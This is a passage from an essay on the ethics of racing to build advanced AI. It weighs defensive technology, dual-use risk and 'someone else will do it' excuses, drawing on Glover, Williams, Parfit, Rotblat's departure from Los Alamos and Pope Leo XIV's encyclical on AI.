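Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, systems that clean indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Like Andreessen, he thinks technology has done far more good than harm, but he doesn't think all of it deserves equal encouragement. He prefers building protective technologies to having a world authority police dangerous ones, because he fears what such an authority could do with its power.

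The main objection is that many technologies serve attack and defence alike. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. Bostrom called advances that help both sides equally "neutral" for security. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. Even safety research can have this problem. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, and those sales brought in the money to build more powerful ones.

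The objection is old. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and dangerous technologies were too intertwined to separate. He thought that attempts to keep military science apart from the rest succeeded for "perhaps half a decade". That is discouraging for anyone who wants a permanent ban, but five years could be plenty for someone who only wants the defence to come first.

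Timing can matter even when attackers and defenders use the same model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the model finds 90% of them in one search. If the defenders search first, they can repair 90. If the model missed the other ten because it can't detect flaws of that kind, the attackers' search finds nothing. If it missed them by chance, the attackers find about nine, and one may be enough for an attack. In that case, the defenders could search again before the attackers get the model, which would leave about one flaw. A company can therefore help defenders by giving software makers access to a model before selling it to everyone, though the repairs only protect organizations, such as hospitals, that install them.

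Defence is harder in biology. An attacker needs one dangerous germ, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it and deliver it to millions of people. An AI model that helps both sides equally may therefore favour the attacker. But some defences, such as air filters and software that checks orders for synthetic DNA, are almost useless for an attack. A government can pay for these now, whatever China does and however fast AI develops.

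## "If we don't, someone else will": the question of responsibility

A government can't blame China for its own failure to pay for air filters, but politicians and executives do point to their rivals to explain the speed of AI development. This invites the inference, which few people state openly, that whoever has no alternative isn't responsible for the outcome. Drago thinks this inference comes with the belief that technology is preordained, which leaves you "blameless for your actions". Researchers can make a similar excuse on a smaller scale when they join an AI company, by saying that somebody else would have taken the job.

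### Excuses and justifications

In a 1956 lecture, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation, justification and excuse. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child has a justification, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning has an excuse.

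"I had no choice" can mean that the alternatives were worse. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The captain might say afterwards that he had no choice, but he chose to sacrifice the cargo to save the crew, and chose well. His defence depends on the alternative being worse, so it fails if the storm was mild or a harbour was near. An executive who says his company has no choice but to race is in the same position, because he could stop but thinks the result would be worse. To defend racing, he has to compare it with the best alternative, which may be slowing down rather than stopping.

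Threats can excuse people who could have acted otherwise, but only within limits. English courts accept duress as a defence to many crimes but not to murder. They also refuse it to people who freely joined a gang and should have foreseen the threats. Both limits weaken AI companies' claim to this excuse, because the companies put other people's lives at risk and entered the race by choice. The founders of Anthropic, for example, left OpenAI to set up a competitor. They may be able to justify that decision, but nobody forced it on them. Governments have a better claim, since a country can't choose whether it has rivals.

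The founders of Mechanize use both defences, calling full automation desirable and inevitable. The two claims are consistent, but inevitability can't excuse the founders for hastening automation, because they admit that hastening it is a choice. If people lose their wages to automation and Mechanize makes it come two years sooner, Mechanize is responsible for those two years of lost wages, whether or not it can justify them.

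Companies mix the two defences when they reason that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a careful company should build it first. The first half sounds like an excuse, and the second is a justification that fails if the company is no more careful than its competitors.

### The weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the job-seeker's excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the job if he doesn't. A hired killer could say the same, but Glover still thought the argument was very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

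Glover first dealt with the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later, feeling some guilt, and each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl. This time no bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts cause a harm, each person who commits one has caused a hundredth of it. An AI researcher who is one of a thousand therefore can't treat her part as zero.

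Replacement is a harder problem, because the total harm may stay the same whatever the scientist does. Asking "what if everybody did that?" doesn't solve it. Here "that" means taking such a job whenever somebody else would have taken it anyway, and if every qualified scientist did so, nothing would change.

Glover looked instead at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal can also encourage others, much as people sell a currency because others are selling it. If he took the job planning to work slowly, he would have to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty might spread to the rest of his life.

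These reasons usually favour refusing, though Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and few other prospects might do better to accept. Most AI researchers are far from that position. But side effects can also favour joining, since someone inside a company can influence her colleagues and report what she finds.

People could easily use this kind of reasoning to rationalise terrible behaviour. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, describes this worry and one possible answer, which is to keep the idea secret. Secrecy is no help with AI companies, which hire thousands of people. If all the recruits say they are more careful than whoever would have taken the job instead, most are comparing themselves with people they have never met.

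### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job would go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should accept, because his family would benefit and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

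Williams thought this would be wrong for George. The calculation treats his opposition to such weapons as one more preference to weigh, though he may have built his life around it. A person who drops his deepest convictions whenever the calculation favours it loses his integrity, because he no longer acts on his own beliefs. Williams also denied that George is as responsible for what the zealous man does as for what he does himself.

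Glover's reply concerned another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. Glover objected that moral feelings can mislead. An atheist with a strict religious upbringing, for example, may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday. He also argued that someone who lets others suffer so that he can avoid doing wrong himself cares too much about his own virtue. Glover thought we could admire a person who can't bring himself to shoot and still think the decision wrong.

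His reply has less force against George, because nobody's life visibly depends on George's answer and the benefit of having a slower man in the job is uncertain. Williams himself thought the traveller should probably shoot. Integrity matters most when refusing is unlikely to harm other people much.

Integrity gives an AI researcher a reason to refuse work only if she is deeply opposed to it, and it doesn't settle whether a colleague without that conviction should refuse too. It is also hard to apply to governments, because a president acts on behalf of millions of people and can't let a rival dominate them just to keep his own conscience clean.

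### Harm that people do together

Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used this kind of case to show that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people who do the harm together are the smallest group that could have prevented it by all acting differently.

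So a researcher should ask what she and her colleagues do together, as well as what would happen if she alone left. The answer depends on who is waiting to replace them. If enough equally good applicants want the jobs, the company can replace the whole staff, and Parfit's group has to include applicants who have done nothing yet. It is hard to blame those applicants for harm they might have done.

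Few people could replace a top AI researcher. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and when that wasn't enough, it reportedly had to add another $500 million. A company that pays so much evidently doesn't expect to find someone equally good quickly. The excuse that someone else will do the work is therefore weakest for the researchers who contribute most, and if many of them stopped together, progress would slow.

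Parfit's principle doesn't show that joining an AI company is wrong, because it applies to groups that do harm overall, and supporters of racing deny that these companies do. A safety researcher might also belong to a different group inside the company, the people who together make its work less dangerous.

### What a replacement changes

Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when they could affect very many people. In most jobs, a replacement would be slightly slower or less careful than the person who refused. These differences are small but not zero, and they can have opposite effects.

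Suppose that a laboratory has 100 researchers on a project that will take 1,000 days. If one candidate refuses a job there, it stays empty for 50 days, and her replacement then works 5% more slowly than she would have. The project loses

50 + 0.05 × 950 = 97.5

days of one person's work, which 100 people can make up in about a day. If a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a day lowers it by 0.01/365, or about 1 in 36,500.

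Now suppose her part of the work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a catastrophic flaw, and she would catch such a flaw 90% of the time. The better choice depends on how often her replacement would catch it.

| | Replacement catches 80% | Replacement catches 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by joining | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Risk removed by refusing | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 36,500 |
| Better choice | Join | Refuse |

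She should join if she would catch the flaw at least 2.7 percentage points more often than her replacement, and otherwise refuse. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 36,500 amounts to about 220,000 deaths on average. On these assumptions her decision matters a great deal, even though refusing would delay the project by only a day. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would also count the lives lost to the delay, since about 170,000 people die every day.

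Nobody knows the real values. Her estimate of her own carefulness is the least reliable, because a large salary gives her a reason to overrate it. Catching a flaw helps only if the company listens to her. The example also leaves out what she and her replacement would each do without the job. Refusing looks better if she would do safety research at a university instead, while joining looks better if her replacement would do that research.

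The argument that someone else will do it excuses a company less than it excuses an employee, because a new company usually adds a competitor to the race rather than replacing one. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams usually meant more danger.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos, had moved from Poland to Britain and joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes his deep sense of betrayal. He still stayed for most of the year. In an interview transcript held by the National Security Archive, he said he had worried that the Germans might find a shortcut.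 When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up long before, he asked to leave.

*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat collected their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of the reasons he collected, only the argument about Japan is a justification for staying. Fear for a career is at best a partial excuse, and curiosity does not justify or excuse staying.

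His departure made almost no difference to the bomb. It also set no example at the time, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. Security officers had compiled a file that portrayed him as a Soviet spy, and although he easily refuted it, he agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone who considered only the immediate effects would have advised him to stay.

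Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had its larger effects later. He moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked him to chair the press conference for a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that Russell and Einstein had signed. Rotblat explains in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that Russell expected technical questions about the hydrogen bomb and that no other signatory had worked on the Manhattan Project. He owed the role to having joined the project as well as to having left it.

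His story is a more complicated case for refusal than people sometimes suggest. His original decision was reasonable, and he stood out because he checked whether his reason for it still held. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### Many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. In the AI race, an engineer can point to her manager, the manager to the chief executive, the chief executive to a competitor, and the government to China. Each is partly right about the pressure they face, so no one ends up being held responsible.

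A person isn't less to blame for a harm because others took part in it. If ten people rob a bank together, each is guilty of the whole robbery. Their guilt can still differ, since the person who planned the robbery did more than the driver. Likewise, an AI company's chief executive bears more responsibility than a new engineer, because the executive has more power and usually knows more about the risks.

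The philosopher Virginia Held offered another reply in 1970. In one of her examples, several strangers find a man trapped under a collapsed building. None of them can free him alone, and they can't agree on how to do it together. Held thought that no single stranger could be blamed for failing to lift the rubble, but that the group could be responsible for failing to organise. People who can't solve a problem alone may therefore share a duty to organise so that they can solve it together.

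Some of Rotblat's colleagues did this. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. According to Physics Today, this was the first time scientists had given a collective opinion on the political and ethical consequences of their discovery. The government ignored them. After Hiroshima they formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists. In 1957 Rotblat and others brought 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, to the Canadian village of Pugwash. They expected to meet only once, but the meetings became a permanent series. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

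Groups like these can fail or fall under someone else's control. A British association of atomic scientists lost its influence after Britain decided to build its own bomb, because its vice-presidents close to the government blocked antinuclear statements. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the event was propaganda and persuaded the others to stay away. Anyone who organises American and Chinese AI researchers will probably face similar pressure from both governments.

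The AI company employees who signed the letter of July 2026 took a first step of this kind. A company that calls for joint action should also give something up, for example by supporting a law that would bind it too.

### Jonas and Winner on the power to build

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics. Earlier moral rules mostly concerned how people treated those around them, but technology now let people harm others who lived far away or hadn't been born. Jonas thought responsibility came from power, and compared this responsibility to a parent's for a newborn, who can offer nothing in return.

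He drew strict rules from this. People should act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth, and when forecasts about humanity's survival conflict, they should give more weight to the more pessimistic one. A person may risk his own life but not everyone's. These rules count heavily against racing if it carries a real risk of extinction.

A supporter of racing can use the same rules to argue for the race by treating permanent Chinese domination as the bad forecast. Jonas wanted human life to be genuine as well as to continue, so he can't dismiss that fear, and his rules give no exact way to compare it with extinction. They do rule out gambling with everyone's life for wealth or glory. Jonas's politics are less appealing. He thought an authoritarian government might be better at imposing the necessary sacrifices, but an unaccountable government could just as easily take the gamble he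 wanted to forbid.

Langdon Winner, who had written about "autonomous technology", turned to responsibility for design in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

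Nobody had plotted against the small farmers, but Winner thought the harvester had political effects as large as those of many laws, because it settled who would own farms and who would work on them. He wanted the public to examine such technologies as carefully as it examines laws. Defenders of the harvester argued that there was no alternative, because the United States had ended a programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964 and tomato growing would have moved to Mexico without machines. Even if they were right, the university could have put more money into cheaper machines for small farms or into help for the workers.

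Winner also thought that some technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. An atomic bomb is too dangerous to be controlled by open vote, so any state that has one needs a strict chain of command. If a superintelligence needed similar secrecy and control by a few people, it would endanger democracy in its owner's country even if those people meant well.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

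Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and Leo addressed this one to non-Catholics too. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) quotes him as writing that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". Leo thus answers the problem of many hands by naming investors, officials and users alongside the engineers.

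Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel, built out of pride, with the slower rebuilding of Jerusalem by a whole community. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from a competitive mentality he sees in business as well as in war. He doesn't think regulation alone can do this. His conditions for weapons are that every decision must be traceable to a person, who can't shift the blame onto the machine, and that the use of force must stay under human control. He also says countries need a shared framework to curb the arms race.

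He is less specific about civilian AI, and his aim of curbing the race may conflict with his aim of ending monopolistic control of the technology and opening it to many cultures. If openness let hundreds of groups build the best models, an agreement to curb the race would be harder to reach and verify. The two aims fit together better if openness means public control over a few developers.

The encyclical had a mixed reception. Vice President Vance called it "profound", and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in its launch. Others in Silicon Valley said the Church wasn't competent to discuss AI. Cusimano Love, who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, replies that the Church runs more than 1,400 universities and, unlike the companies, has no AI to sell. Having no AI to sell is a reason to trust the Church's motives, but it doesn't show that its advice would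 work.

A more serious objection is that restraint might bind only one side. National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?* (2026) reports that a company that restrained itself could be ruined while less scrupulous competitors took over. Brian Green, a technology ethicist who has advised the Vatican on AI, thinks the United States is at least willing to listen to the pope, whereas China is "absolutely not willing". If he is right, a moral appeal from Rome would hold back only Americans. Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, saw no evidence that either government wanted to negotiate restraint. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it.

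The theologian Charles Camosy answered critics who called Leo naive. He said that the pope calls for cooperation because it is the best option, not because it is likely, and pointed out that rivals cooperated in the Cold War to avoid disaster. Critics also overlook that Leo asks for a shared framework, which would bind both sides. Their objection is stronger against his position on nuclear weapons, because he rejects the belief that deterrence is indispensable to security. Critics can fairly ask what a country would rely on if it alone gave up its deterrent. Glover warned that such a country might be destroyed, however noble its decision. But Leo accepts self-defence under strict conditions, as in Ukraine's resistance to Russia, so he isn't asking countries to leave themselves helpless.

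### Impossible duties and unfair ones

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no one can stop the AI race, no one has a duty to stop it. The principle is sound, but it excuses people only from what they can't do. An engineer who can't stop the race can still report a flaw or turn down a project. A chief executive can support a rule that would bind his own company. The US president can offer China a limit that would bind both countries equally and see how it responds.

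People can also be responsible for their own inability to act. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a president who rejects global rules on AI can't later cite their absence as proof that he had no choice. But if the United States offered a fair and verifiable limit and China refused it, Washington's claim that it had no alternative would be much more believable.

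The other objection is that it is unfair for a careful company to lose its business, or a careful country its security, while others carry on. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in 1993 that morality requires people to do only their fair share of good, even when others do less than theirs. On that view, Anthropic need not make up for every competitor's carelessness.

Murphy's argument is about helping people, however, and a company that builds dangerous AI may be imposing a risk on them. A driver can't defend speeding past a school by saying it would be unfair to slow down while others speed. The comparison isn't exact, because a company that drops out may leave the race to someone worse, while a driver who slows down doesn't make the other cars more dangerous. But a company that relies on that difference is offering a justification again, and has to show that staying in the race makes people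 safer.

Fairness also counts against whoever keeps racing while others hold back. Glover saw nothing unfair in staying at home on election day, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas someone who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the others push harder. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) replies that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if nobody else bears a burden. A company that keeps racing during an agreed pause acts unfairly on either view, because it takes customers and staff from the companies that stopped.

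Promising to hold back if others do the same avoids most of the unfairness, because nobody has to make the sacrifice alone. But somebody has to make the first offer and help pay for the inspections, and the largest companies and the two governments can do this most easily.
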